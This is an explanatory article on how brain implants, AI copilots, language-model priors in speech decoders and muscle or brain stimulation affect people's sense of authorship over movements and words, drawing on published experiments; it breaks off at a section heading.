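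In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) asked a man with a brain implant to open or close his hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb. The system produced the movement he was attempting on half of the trials and the opposite movement on the other half. After each trial, he said whether he had generated the movement. In one experiment, he saw the result on a virtual hand that covered his real one. He said yes on 93.8% of trials when the movement matched his attempt and on 5.2% when it was the opposite. In another experiment, his real hand moved but he couldn't see it, so he could only feel the result. He said yes on 97.5% of matching trials and 8.8% of opposite ones.

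In a third experiment, what he felt conflicted with what he saw. He said yes on 69% of trials when he felt the right movement but saw the wrong one, and on 52% when he saw the right one but felt the wrong one. What he felt counted for somewhat more than what he saw. This does not contradict Evans and colleagues, whose volunteers moved a cursor and had no moving hand to feel. The mixed trials are hard to interpret because the virtual and real hands did opposite things and the question could have referred to either movement.

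The feedback changed the brain signal as well as his answers. Before the hand moved, activity in his motor cortex reflected what he was attempting. Afterwards, it resembled the movement the machine had made more than the one he had intended. When his muscles made the wrong movement, the decoder found less evidence for the movement he was attempting and more for its opposite. Anyone using such recordings to check what a user meant to do would need the signal from before the device acted.

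Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, used a clock to study the same man. He held a ball and squeezed it whenever he liked, and a tone followed 300 milliseconds after the squeeze. He then reported where the clock hand had been when he intended to move, when his hand moved or when the tone sounded.

In separate blocks of trials, the researchers removed one part of this sequence. They removed the intention by stimulating his muscles at arbitrary moments, the action by switching off the stimulation after he tried to squeeze, or the effect by leaving out the tone. The table gives his reports in milliseconds before the hand actually moved, or would have moved if the stimulation had been on.

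| Condition | Reported time of intention | Reported time of movement |
|---|---|---|
| He intended to squeeze and his hand closed | 597 ms before | 526 ms before |
| The machine closed his hand unprompted | No intention | 355 ms before |
| He intended to squeeze but his hand stayed still | 796 ms before | No movement |

He reported both the movement and the tone as happening about half a second before they did, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the times themselves. The movement seemed to happen 171 milliseconds earlier when he had intended it than when the machine moved his hand unprompted. Intending a movement therefore appears to make it seem closer in time to the intention. The movement has a similar effect on the intention, which seemed to come 199 milliseconds later when his hand closed than when it stayed still. When he intended the movement and his hand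 closed, he perceived the two as only 71 milliseconds apart. Removing the tone made no clear difference to the perceived time of the intention or the movement.

This result is evidence that his brain treated intended and unintended movements differently. It is weaker evidence about what he felt, because nobody asked him during these trials whether a movement was his own. Unintended movements were also unexpected, and surprise might have changed when he perceived them. The perceived time of the tone did not change, which counts against a general effect of surprise, but the tone was easy to predict because it always followed the movement at the same interval.

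In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) reexamined the trials on which the man had seen one movement and felt another. The feedback alone could not explain his answers on these trials. The phase of a rhythm of about 8 cycles per second in his motor cortex, meaning its position between peak and trough, predicted whether he would say that he had generated the movement. The prediction was strongest about 250 milliseconds before the hand moved, before he had seen or felt anything. The strength of the rhythm made no difference.

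EEG recordings from 30 healthy people controlling a virtual hand and another 10 lifting a finger showed a similar relationship. If the rhythm contributes to the feeling of agency, the same result from the same device could feel like a person's own doing at one moment and not at another. The relationship is only a correlation so far, because nobody has altered the rhythm to see whether the feeling changes.

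In the experiment with 30 people, participants imagined squeezing their right hand, and a virtual hand closed a few seconds later. On two-thirds of the trials, the hand closed between 3 and 5.5 seconds after the cue regardless of their brain activity. Participants rated how far they felt they had generated the movement on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 5.75 for the trials they didn't control and 5.57 for the trials they did. When the researchers revealed the deception, every participant said they had been unaware of it.

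The averages do not measure how strong the feeling was, because Bertoni and colleagues asked participants to treat 5 as the midpoint and to use the whole scale. The comparison is also imperfect, because participants chose when to start on the real trials but followed a cue on the false ones. Even so, each participant went through about 200 false trials without discovering that the hand was moving by itself.

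### The piano that seemed to play itself

Nancy Smith had the opposite experience, causing the notes without feeling that she was. In *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a decoder on signals from her posterior parietal cortex as she attempted to move individual fingers on cue, then assigned each finger to a piano key. When the keys seemed to press themselves, she told the researchers, "I did not have to move my fingers to make it happen."

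Aflalo and colleagues then tried to find out why. Smith and a second participant, a man with similar implants, watched a clock and either shrugged a shoulder or attempted to squeeze a hand whenever they felt the urge. Parietal activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the urge they reported. Its timing was more closely tied to the movement than to the urge.

In another experiment, Smith chose freely among three movements and made them one after another. Information about her next movement appeared in the signal at about the time she was making the current one. When she paused for longer between movements, it appeared at least 1.9 seconds before the next movement. Aflalo and colleagues speculate that something similar happened at the piano. Her brain may have been preparing the next note of a familiar tune while she was still playing the previous one, and the decoder may have acted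 on that preparation.

A simple decoder is prone to this mistake because it only classifies the activity at a given moment as closer to rest or to movement. Once Smith knew which movement she was going to make, her brain activity settled about halfway between the two. It then drifted towards the movement pattern and could cross the boundary before she felt any urge. Aflalo and colleagues designed a decoder that also used the order of these stages. On the recorded data, its output matched the time she meant to move. They did not report whether it would have made her feel more that she was playing the piano herself.

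The early signal could suggest that Smith's brain, or the machine, was deciding for her. To test this, Aflalo and colleagues let her choose whether to take part in each trial before she knew which movement it would involve. She took part in about 65% of 286 trials. Planning activity developed in those trials but was absent or soon died away in the others. In Caltech's *New insights into the neuroscience behind conscious awareness of choice*, Aflalo concludes that the signals "were not making the choice for Nancy" but were helping to carry it out.

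That conclusion is convincing for an experiment in which she had just agreed to move, but it does not imply that a device can safely act on every early signal. A pianist who agrees to play a tune has not approved each note, and may want to stop halfway through. People can cancel a movement until about 200 milliseconds before it starts, and a device that acts earlier takes away that chance.

The problem may be smaller for implants in the motor cortex, which is closer to the muscles in the pathway that controls movement. In the man in Ohio, the average firing of neurons there rose at almost exactly the time he reported intending to move, give or take about 120 milliseconds. But he reported his movements as happening about half a second earlier than they did. If he reported his intentions too early by a similar amount, the firing came well before he was aware of them.

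Synchron's error signal, which the company says it can detect before the user notices a mistake, also comes from the motor cortex. Tom Oxley, Synchron's chief executive, says in a Nature article republished by Scientific American that the company has to decide what to do with the signal. Correcting mistakes automatically would make the device faster, but the device would then be acting on the user's behalf. With automatic correction, a false alarm would replace an option the user wanted, and outsiders cannot check how often the signal is right because the work is unpublished.

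### Disowning an action and claiming one

Smith disowned notes she had meant to play. This evidence is striking but thin, because it consists of one woman's remarks about some of her sessions, and the later experiments measured the timing of her brain activity rather than her sense of agency at the piano. Evans and colleagues did measure whether volunteers felt in control. At the longest delay, the volunteers denied being in control on 42% of trials, although their own brain signals were moving the cursor. They also denied it on 16% of trials without a delay, so the delay explains only part of the denials.

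The opposite error is to claim an action one did not intend. Evans's volunteers claimed control of a cursor that was moving at random, and Bertoni's claimed control of a hand that was following a timer, but all of them had been trying to produce that kind of movement. The experiments therefore show that people readily take credit for a result they wanted when a machine produced it, but not whether they would claim one they did not intend.

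There is much less evidence that people claim results they did not want as their own. When all the feedback the man in Ohio received contradicted his attempt, he claimed the movement as his own on fewer than one trial in ten. The EEG volunteers claimed a reversed cursor's movement more often, on 20% to 34% of trials, but sometimes the reversed cursor had gone mostly the right way. People usually noticed when a device plainly did the opposite of what they were attempting.

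The tasks made this easy to notice. Participants usually got their aim from an arrow or a spoken cue, and when they could choose when to move, the movement itself was usually fixed in advance. People's aims in ordinary life are often vaguer. Someone using an implant to choose between two similar replies may have only a slight preference, and Johansson and Hall's participants usually didn't notice when they were handed a photograph they had rejected. An implant user could plausibly accept the wrong reply in the same way, particularly if an AI had guessed the goal as well as helping to reach it, though none of these experiments tested that.

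### How far the results apply to other implant users

Only three people with implants took part in this research: the man in Ohio, Smith and the second parietal participant. The three papers on the man in Ohio are not independent, and Bertoni and colleagues partly reanalysed trials from the other two. Serino and colleagues collected 844 agency judgements from him, so there is little doubt that false feedback changed his answers, but more trials with him would not show whether other users would answer the same way.

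He may have been unusual, because he had practised with the system for years and was used to waiting more than a second for his hand to respond. He also had some remaining sensation in his arm and may have learned to recognise a movement by how the stimulation felt on his skin. Serino and colleagues add that the injury may have changed how his brain represents movement. But his tendency to accept matching movements and reject opposite ones is probably common, because healthy EEG users showed a weaker version of it.

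The finding that touch counts for more than sight is less likely to apply widely. Many implant users control a cursor or select options on a screen, so there is no movement for them to feel. They have to rely on what they see, as Evans's volunteers did, although implant decoders are usually far more accurate than the decoding in that study. Better decoding should help users notice when the cursor goes somewhere they did not intend, but not when software has taken it where they wanted it to go.

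## Whose action is it when AI completes what the brain signal leaves out?

Developers use AI to complete actions because most brain signals carry too little information to specify a whole action. Picking up a cup requires a three-dimensional path, a suitable grip and the right amount of force. Electrodes in the cortex can supply much of that information, but an EEG cap may distinguish only a few broad commands, such as left and right. An AI model can fill in the rest from context, such as what is on the table and what people usually do with it.

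Engineers call this shared autonomy. A person shares control with an AI that infers the person's goal and helps to reach it. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes two forms. In goal selection, the user indicates an object and the machine carries out the whole movement. In predictive shared control, the user and the machine both steer throughout, so the designer needs a rule for combining their commands.

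### Sharing the steering

The simplest rule is a weighted average:

output = (1 − α) × user command + α × AI command

The weight α ranges from 0, where the AI has no effect, to 1, where the user has none. Suppose the decoder reads a command to move right at 10 cm per second, while the AI estimates that the user wants a target straight above and commands 10 cm per second upwards. With α at 0.3, the cursor moves right at 7 cm per second and up at 3. With α at 0.7, the two speeds are swapped.

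The "user command" in this formula is the decoder's estimate of what the user intended. The formula gives the same output whether the user was trying to go up, in which case the AI has corrected the decoder, or wanted to go right, in which case the AI has overruled the user.

According to *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), choosing α, the AI's share of control, is usually the hard part, because the best value depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and how uncertain the machine is. Many designers let α rise with the AI's confidence about the goal. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) points out that users often lose control when that confidence is high. If the AI is confident but wrong, the user has the least power to object when an objection is most needed. A more cautious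 system avoids this, but it helps only when the goal is already obvious.

Averaging can also produce something nobody intended. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) shows that a blend of two safe paths can be unsafe. If a wheelchair user steers left around a pillar and the AI steers right, the average goes straight into the pillar.

### The UCLA copilot

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested blending at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) with four people wearing EEG caps. Three had no paralysis and moved their hands or feet to give commands. The fourth, a man paralysed from the waist down, attempted to move his left leg, right leg or both legs, or kept still, and the decoder turned these four patterns into left, right, up and down.

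In the first task, participants moved a cursor to one of eight small targets arranged in a circle and held it there for half a second. The AI, which Lee and colleagues call a copilot, was not given the participant's target, so it inferred the target from the cursor's position and decoded velocity so far. Twenty times a second, it gave each possible target, including the one in the centre, a "charge" between 0 and 1. Targets with more charge pulled the cursor more strongly. If the cursor kept drifting to the upper right, the target there would gain charge and pull the cursor towards it.

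Lee and colleagues trained the copilot with a simulated user that always aimed at the correct target but responded late and sometimes veered off course. The copilot earned a reward whenever the cursor got closer to that target, so it could learn to compensate for a noisy decoder. But the simulated user never switched targets halfway, which left the copilot with no examples for learning to tell noise from a change of mind.

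The final velocity was 0.6 times the decoded velocity plus 0.3 times the copilot's. This equals the blending rule with α at one third, with the resulting velocity reduced by a tenth. The AI did not necessarily produce a third of the movement, because its share also depends on how large the two commands were and whether they pointed the same way.

In the preprint's analysis, the paralysed man hit 4.3 times as many targets per minute with the copilot, and the other participants hit about 2.3 times as many. The published abstract, reproduced in *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*, gives a 3.9-fold gain for the paralysed man. Most of the gain came at the end of the movement. The copilot did not significantly reduce the time participants took to first touch the target, but it cut the median time they then spent settling on it from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. The participants seem to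 have moved the cursor to the target largely by themselves, with the AI mostly helping them to stop there.

In the second task, participants steered a robotic arm over a table to move four coloured blocks to four crosses in a given order. A vision model located the blocks and crosses through a camera. The arm automatically picked up a block when it came within 2.54 cm, and automatically put it down near a cross. UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed man finished in about six and a half minutes with the AI and could not do the task without it.

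The figures for working without AI come from a simpler task with one block at a time. According to the supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), the paralysed man succeeded in 0 of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants together managed 25 of 80 without it and 63 of 80 with it. To grasp a block without the copilot, participants had to keep the arm hovering near it for four seconds, which is difficult with a noisy signal. Another way of triggering the grasp might have made the difference smaller.

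In this task the user indicated the block by steering to it, and the AI supplied the grasp. But in four of the paralysed man's seven attempts at the full sequence, Lee and colleagues used an earlier version that also took the direction of movement into account when selecting a block or cross. That version once picked up the wrong block and twice failed to put a block down where it should have. He could see such mistakes and could undo them by putting the block back.

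Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer not involved in the study, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* that the approach helps "without taking control away from the user". That is a fair description of the arm, but it is less clearly true of the cursor, where the AI contributed to every movement. Lee and colleagues measured speed and accuracy, not how much control people felt. Fernández also cautioned that there was only one patient and the tasks did not resemble daily life. Nor was the patient typical. The team tried two other people with paraplegia for a day, but stopped because the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well.

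The experimenters also set the goals, so they could check whether the AI had helped with the right one. At home, only the user knows the goal, and it may not be on the AI's list of possible goals. If someone rests the cursor between two icons while deciding, the AI could move it onto one of them.

### Filling in a sentence

When someone with a speech implant tries to talk, a neural network estimates which speech sounds they are attempting. A second program uses a dictionary and common word sequences to turn those sounds into a list of candidate sentences. *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (2026) explains that a language model then rescores the list, and the system speaks the sentence with the best score.

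*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) notes that every high-performing speech implant relies heavily on a language model. In an early system by Moses and colleagues, the language model lowered the median share of wrong words by 35 percentage points.

The underlying rule is Bayes' theorem:

P(sentence | signal) ∝ P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first term on the right measures how well the recorded brain activity fits a sentence. The second is the language prior, a language model's estimate of how likely the sentence is without the brain signal. The decoder multiplies the two for each candidate sentence, then scales the results so they add up to one.

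Suppose a woman tries to say "I'd love to see them". The brain signal favours that sentence over "I'd like to see them" by 2 to 1, but the language prior favours "like" by 5 to 1 (both figures are invented).

| | A: "I'd love to see them" | B: "I'd like to see them" |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the signal | 2 | 1 |
| Language prior | 1 | 5 |
| Product | 2 | 5 |
| Probability | 2/7, or 29% | 5/7, or 71% |

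A decoder that chose at random according to these probabilities would produce B with probability 5/7, while one that always picked the likelier sentence would produce B every time. If the figures are accurate, B is the best guess and will be right five times out of seven. But the guess will be wrong whenever someone meant the less usual sentence, so over many sentences a strong prior would pull a person's speech towards common phrasing.

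Designers can weaken the prior by raising it to a power below 1. At a power of one half, the 5 becomes about 2.2, and B is still more likely, at 53%. Below about 0.43, A becomes more likely. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026), a study of recordings from outside the skull, got its best results at half weight. The best weight fell as the researchers combined more brain responses to the same word. The brain signal helped particularly with verbs, while the language model contributed most to function words such as "the" and "of". A better signal can also make A more likely without weakening the prior. If the brain activity favoured "love" by 10 to 1, A would have a probability of two thirds.

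The prior often helps, because decoders confuse words that sound alike. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) lists "fifty" decoded as "fifteen" and "cases" as "taxes" in sentences that had not gone through this rescoring step. Context would probably rule out "taxes" in a sentence about a hospital, but it would help much less in deciding whether someone owes fifty dollars or fifteen.

The woman in the example might well accept "like". The sentence is fluent, arrives when she expects it and is nearly what she meant, so she may not notice the mismatch. Correcting it would also take time and effort. The system speaks only the final sentence, so she can't tell that "love" fit her brain signals better. Her acceptance is a prediction rather than a finding, but Johansson and Hall's participants missed a bigger substitution when they accepted the photograph they had just rejected. Some decoders also use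 earlier output as context for later sentences, so a mistake that she accepts could make similar mistakes more likely.

*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests direct editing and confirmation when the context conflicts with what the user means. It recommends judging assistance by whether it reduces the total effort of correction while preserving the distinctions the user intended. If users stopped correcting small differences, a system could fail to preserve those distinctions without anyone noticing.

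In the extreme case, the brain signal carries no information, so it fits every sentence equally well and the formula returns the language prior alone. Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, found that several EEG-to-text models were close to this extreme. The models scored about the same whether the researchers trained and tested them on EEG or on random noise. The usual test had hidden the problem by giving the model the correct previous word before each guess, which at least tripled the scores. Without that help, the models often began with "He was", whatever the real text said. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) notes that several well-known systems still depend on this kind of test.

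Speech implants have much better signals and far less of this problem. But a language model can write a fluent sentence without any brain signal, so fluency is not evidence that the words came from the user's brain.

### Separating a thought from an instruction

Most speech implants decode attempted speech, in which the user physically tries to talk, even if nobody can understand the result. This is tiring, and having to control breathing slows it down. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) investigated whether users could imagine speaking instead.

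In four people with ALS or a stroke, imagining a word produced activity in the motor cortex similar to that produced by trying to say it, but usually weaker. Three of the participants then used a decoder that turned imagined sentences into text in real time. It got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and between 26% and 54% wrong with 125,000 words, which two participants tried. A decoder this uncertain has to rely on predictions about which words are likely, so a system that is easier to use because people only imagine speaking may also leave more of the sentence to the AI.

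The similarity between attempted and imagined speech creates a privacy problem, because a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also pick up imagined sentences at a rate above chance. Kunz and colleagues tested whether they could decode inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. Two participants silently counted coloured shapes on a screen, with no instruction to use words. The decoded numbers tended to rise over the course of each trial. The researchers had chosen a language model that treated every number independently, so it could not have produced the rising order.

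Freer thinking was much harder to decode. When participants thought about something like a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not publish the phrases because they did not know whether the phrases matched the participants' thoughts. That was sensible, because a language model will produce some plausible phrases from a poor signal, and readers could easily have mistaken them for someone's private thoughts.

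Attempted and inner speech also differed in the same way regardless of the word. Kunz and colleagues call this difference a motor-intent dimension, and they found it even in a man who could move only his eyes. They used recordings of both kinds of speech to train a decoder to treat inner speech as silence. In tests on recorded data, the decoder ignored inner speech and still decoded attempted speech well, but they had not yet tried it in live use.

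That approach cannot work for a device meant to decode inner speech. For such devices, Kunz and colleagues tested a lock that opened only when the user thought of a particular keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system was right 98.75% of the time about whether she had used the keyword.

Opening the lock shows that the user wants to say something, but not that they want to say everything they think while it is open. A man who thinks "tell him he's wrong" may be composing a reply, rehearsing one he will never send or remembering an old argument. With attempted speech, he has to try to say each word, and the device can treat that effort as an instruction to say it. Inner speech is more comfortable because it removes the effort, but the designer then needs another way to tell when the user has decided to speak.

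### Bradford Smith and Grok

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and cannot speak. The implant lets him move a computer cursor to type and edit videos. He also uses Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to draft replies, and an AI copy of his old voice can read his words aloud. Victor Tangermann describes this in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, which draws on Smith's interview with MIT Technology Review.

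He had invited questions on X with the words "I am typing this with my brain". One of his answers described "typing this straight from my brain" and contained several long dashes, which are common in chatbot writing. He told MIT Technology Review that he had given Grok some text and asked it to write full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said.

The implant read his intended cursor movements, not what he wanted to say, and the chatbot Grok supplied much of the wording. He was controlling the computer with his brain, as he said, but readers would naturally assume he had also composed the sentences.

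Bradford Smith's claim of responsibility is reasonable if he read the drafts before posting them, just as executives are responsible for letters that they sign but an assistant wrote. That does not make him the author of every phrase, and he did not claim to be. When a friend wanted ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith picked the AI's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots. "What a creative and funny idea," he said afterwards. He knew that the idea had come from the AI, but the friend, who heard it in a copy of Smith's voice, might not have.

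The woman in the earlier example had thought of her own sentence, but had no way to see that the language prior had changed a word. Bradford Smith's chatbot contributed far more, but he could see its suggestions and reject them.

Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that there is "a trade-off between speed and accuracy". Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, is more worried about the long term. In the Nature article that Scientific American republished, she suggests a chatbot that mediated all of a person's communication would probably have an outsized influence on what they say. She thinks people absorb what they express into their identity, so the chatbot would gradually shape how they think.

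This is plausible, particularly since experiments have found that autocomplete can shift opinions without any implant. Someone who types slowly with a cursor also has a stronger reason to accept a draft than someone who can easily rewrite it. But one man's posts cannot show whether this has happened to him. Tangermann also raises the possibility that Musk could influence the answers. He offers no evidence that Musk has done so, but Musk does control every stage between the electrodes and the reader through Neuralink, xAI and X.

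### Speed, control and the alternative

Matt Angle of Paradromics describes adding AI as an "interesting dial" that lets users trade agency for speed. In the blending rule, the dial is α, and in a speech decoder it is the weight of the language prior. When AI drafts the words, users trade away more agency for more speed, and the Nature article reports that Grok helps a Neuralink volunteer who cannot speak to produce synthetic speech at a typical conversational pace.

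In other designs, the AI intervenes only at certain moments instead of constantly blending its actions with the user's. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), the copilot takes over only when it estimates that its action is worth more than the user's across the possible goals. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes that users set a limit, such as losing control no more than 10% of the time. In a Mario video game, one of its methods achieved nearly the best possible score while intervening 21% of the time. Such a limit restricts how often the AI intervenes but doesn't account for how much each intervention matters, so an AI could stay within 10% and still take over when the choice matters most to the user.

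*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites research in which a highly automated system outperformed direct brain control, but users preferred to have more control. But direct control is hard work. An editorial, *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* (2026), highlights a system in which more automation reduced users' workload without reducing accuracy.

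Assistance can also create work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, favour giving AI a more active role, but they acknowledge the objection that users would become supervisors who have to keep checking plausible output for mistakes. They respond that the AI should show how confident it is and ask when it is unsure. This would help with obvious ambiguity, but not when the AI is confident in a wrong sentence because that sentence is so common. Each question would also take some of the time the AI was meant to save.

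How much control a user keeps also depends on when they get a chance to object.

| System | What the AI fills in | When the user can object |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA cursor | Part of every movement | During the movement, by steering against it |
| UCLA robotic arm | The grasp and the release | Afterwards, by moving the block back |
| Speech implant that speaks at once | Words the signal left uncertain | After other people have heard the sentence |
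| Bradford Smith's use of Grok | Much of the wording | Before he posts the reply |

By this measure, Bradford Smith is in a better position than someone whose speech implant speaks immediately, even though AI writes far more of his text. A speech implant could also let its user check each sentence by displaying it before speaking it, but this would slow conversation. A designer could limit the delay to sentences with serious consequences.

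Handing part of an action to AI looks different when the alternative is being unable to act at all. The paralysed man at UCLA failed all 32 attempts to move a block without the copilot. By taking over the grasp, the AI gave him more agency. Lee, a co-author of the study, argues in the University of Illinois's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) that such a device could let paralysed people do daily tasks that now require constant help from caregivers. Like the AI, caregivers guess what people want and sometimes get it wrong. People without paralysis do not consciously control each muscle when they pick up a cup either, and nobody thinks this makes the action less their own.

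This is a strong argument for using AI to help people carry out a goal they already have, but a weaker one for letting it supply the goal or the opinion. The experimenters had told the man which block to move, so he had a goal before the copilot did anything, and he could see whether it had moved the right one. A person who accepts a drafted reply because writing another would take ten minutes can now answer, but may be saying something they would not have chosen to say if typing were easy. Better decoders could reduce this problem without any change to the AI, because faster typing would give that person more control.

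## Can stimulation change what people do or want without their noticing?

In shared autonomy, the AI completes something the user is already trying to do. Stimulation can also affect someone who is trying to do something else, or nothing at all. It can move a muscle, produce an urge to move, or alter a mood or preference for months. The evidence is best for movements, because researchers can trigger a finger tap hundreds of times in an afternoon. Many of the most striking reports of altered moods and preferences each describe a single patient.

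### "You did" and "I am looking for my slippers"

Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, operated on people with epilepsy while they were awake. He stimulated the surface of the brain to find out which tissue he could safely remove. Stimulating the motor cortex could make a patient's hand close. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), Penfield recalls that he often asked patients about these movements and they always answered, "I didn't do that. You did."

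José Delgado, a physiologist at Yale, had a patient who reacted very differently. *Neurorights in History* recounts that Delgado first put electrodes in animals and later in people for diagnosis and treatment. In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), he describes stimulating the patient's internal capsule, a bundle of fibres beneath the cortex. The patient's head turned and the body slowly followed, as if the patient were looking for something. Delgado repeated this six times over two days. The patient regarded the movement as spontaneous and always gave a reason for it, such as "I am looking for my slippers" or "I heard a noise".

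The patient may have invented reasons afterwards, like the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen. But Delgado could not rule out that the current had caused a hallucination. If the patient hallucinated a noise, the explanation was honest and roughly correct, and the stimulation had caused both the movement and the patient's reason for it.

Another of his patients had no doubt that the stimulation was causing the movement. A current in the left parietal cortex closed the patient's right hand for five seconds. When asked to keep the fingers straight, the patient tried and failed, then said, "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will."

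A fist that closes for no reason is hard to mistake for one's own action, especially on an operating table with a surgeon holding an electrode. Turning to look around is easier to mistake because people do it all day without planning to. The site of stimulation probably matters too. According to *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, a paper on intentional action, patients may feel that movements caused by stimulating the primary motor cortex come from outside. Stimulating the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, can produce movements that they identify as their own.

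### Can a magnetic pulse choose a hand?

Unlike Delgado's patient, the healthy volunteers in a 1992 study by Brasil-Neto and colleagues chose between options. The study used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that sets off currents in the brain underneath. The volunteers chose whether to lift their left or right index finger only after they heard the coil click. When the pulse was aimed at the motor cortex on one side, they more often chose the opposite hand, which that side controls. They did not notice any influence on their choice.

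The bias appeared mainly when people responded within 200 milliseconds, which is very little time to hear a click, choose a hand and start to move it. Slower choices showed no effect. The pulse may have triggered a movement that the volunteer had already partly prepared, which is a much smaller effect than changing a decision.

Even the smaller effect is doubtful. Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett could not reproduce it in 2003, although Hallett had co-authored the original study. The 1992 result does not show that a machine can make someone's choice for them, though it is still cited as proof of this in discussions of free will.

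A more recent experiment had a similar difficulty. In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) gave 12 people a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex that was too weak to move the hand or cause any feeling in it. The pulse was meant to make the neurons easier to activate, so that people would press a key sooner. Participants rated their agency much higher than when a machine moved their finger, and the ratings did not differ significantly from those for a sham pulse over an unrelated part of the brain. But the main test found no significant difference in reaction time either, so the pulse may have gone unnoticed because it did very little.

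### Moving someone just before they move

Electrical muscle stimulation, which moved the hand of the man in Ohio, acts on the muscle rather than the brain. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) used it to find out how early a machine can move people while they still feel that they did it themselves. Twelve people tapped a target as soon as it appeared on a screen. On each trial, the machine made their ring finger tap at a random time between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. They then rated the tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

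When the stimulation came at the same moment as the target, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, close to when people would have tapped anyway, the average was 6.81, but they tapped no faster. At timings in between, taps that were up to 80 milliseconds faster got an average rating of 5.13, while those that were about 160 milliseconds faster got 1.89.

Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If g is the number of milliseconds gained, the curve is

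agency = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.017 × (g − 77.6)))

The curve gives 0.79 when no time is gained, 0.49 at the recommended gain of 80 milliseconds and 0.20 at 160. The paper's subtitle describes the technique as working "without compromising agency", which is too generous given the drop at the recommended gain.

A rating near the middle could mean that every tap felt partly like the person's own, or that some taps felt completely that way and others not at all. The ratings varied widely, and the second explanation fits at least one participant, who said of the taps rated 7, "I did not notice that I was moved". The machine had been faster than the person on many of those trials. This is good evidence that a machine can cause a movement without the person noticing, as long as the person was about to make the same movement.

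The intention was essential. In a second experiment, 12 new people relaxed while the machine tapped for them with the same delay after the target. Their average rating was 1.1, almost the lowest possible.

### When the machine and the person disagree

Unlike those experiments, the one in *Whose Touch Is This?* (Tajima and colleagues, 2022) gave its 15 participants a choice between two answers. They saw a colour word in coloured ink and had to tap with the left or right hand according to either the word or the colour, which is easy to get wrong. The machine also made one of their hands tap, sometimes the correct one and sometimes the wrong one.

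When the person and the machine tapped the same answer, people felt more responsible if it was right. When they tapped different answers, the responsibility ratings depended strongly on which of them had tapped first. People generally knew when the machine had tapped first. Both of their hands had moved, which was an obvious clue. A device that changed a choice before any movement began would not give them that clue.

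The bias towards good results is more worrying for someone who relies on AI. If people claim a machine's successes and disown its failures, they will overestimate how well they do on their own. Tajima and colleagues note that people show the same bias when no machine is involved.

A newer design avoids most disagreements by waiting for the person to start. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, recorded the electrical activity that appears in a muscle shortly before it visibly moves, then stimulated the same muscle. This still saves time because stimulation contracts a muscle faster than the nervous system normally does. In a simple test, 12 people pressed a sensor 23 milliseconds sooner than they did unaided.

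The same people then had to press when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. For comparison, the older kind of device stimulated them at a fixed time whichever light came on. They rated how much they felt in control on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Device | Time saved on green lights, against practice trials | Rating on green lights | Rating on red lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulates at a fixed time | 26 ms | 3.5 | 1.5 |
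| Waits for the person's own muscle signal | 16 ms | 5.3 | 6.1 |

With the fixed-time device, people rarely managed to keep still on a red light. "I tried not to move," one said. On green lights, half the participants were sometimes unsure whether they or the machine had started the movement. The newer device was ten milliseconds slower and left the decision to the person, although it sometimes activated when it should not have.

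In this experiment, the fixed-time device saved 26 milliseconds and scored 3.5 for agency, while Kasahara and colleagues had found higher ratings for savings of up to 80 milliseconds. Both experiments used a seven-point scale but worded the question differently. People also seem to judge each device against the others they have just tried, so a single rating is weak evidence of how much agency a device preserves in everyday use.

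### Devices that follow a person's own signals

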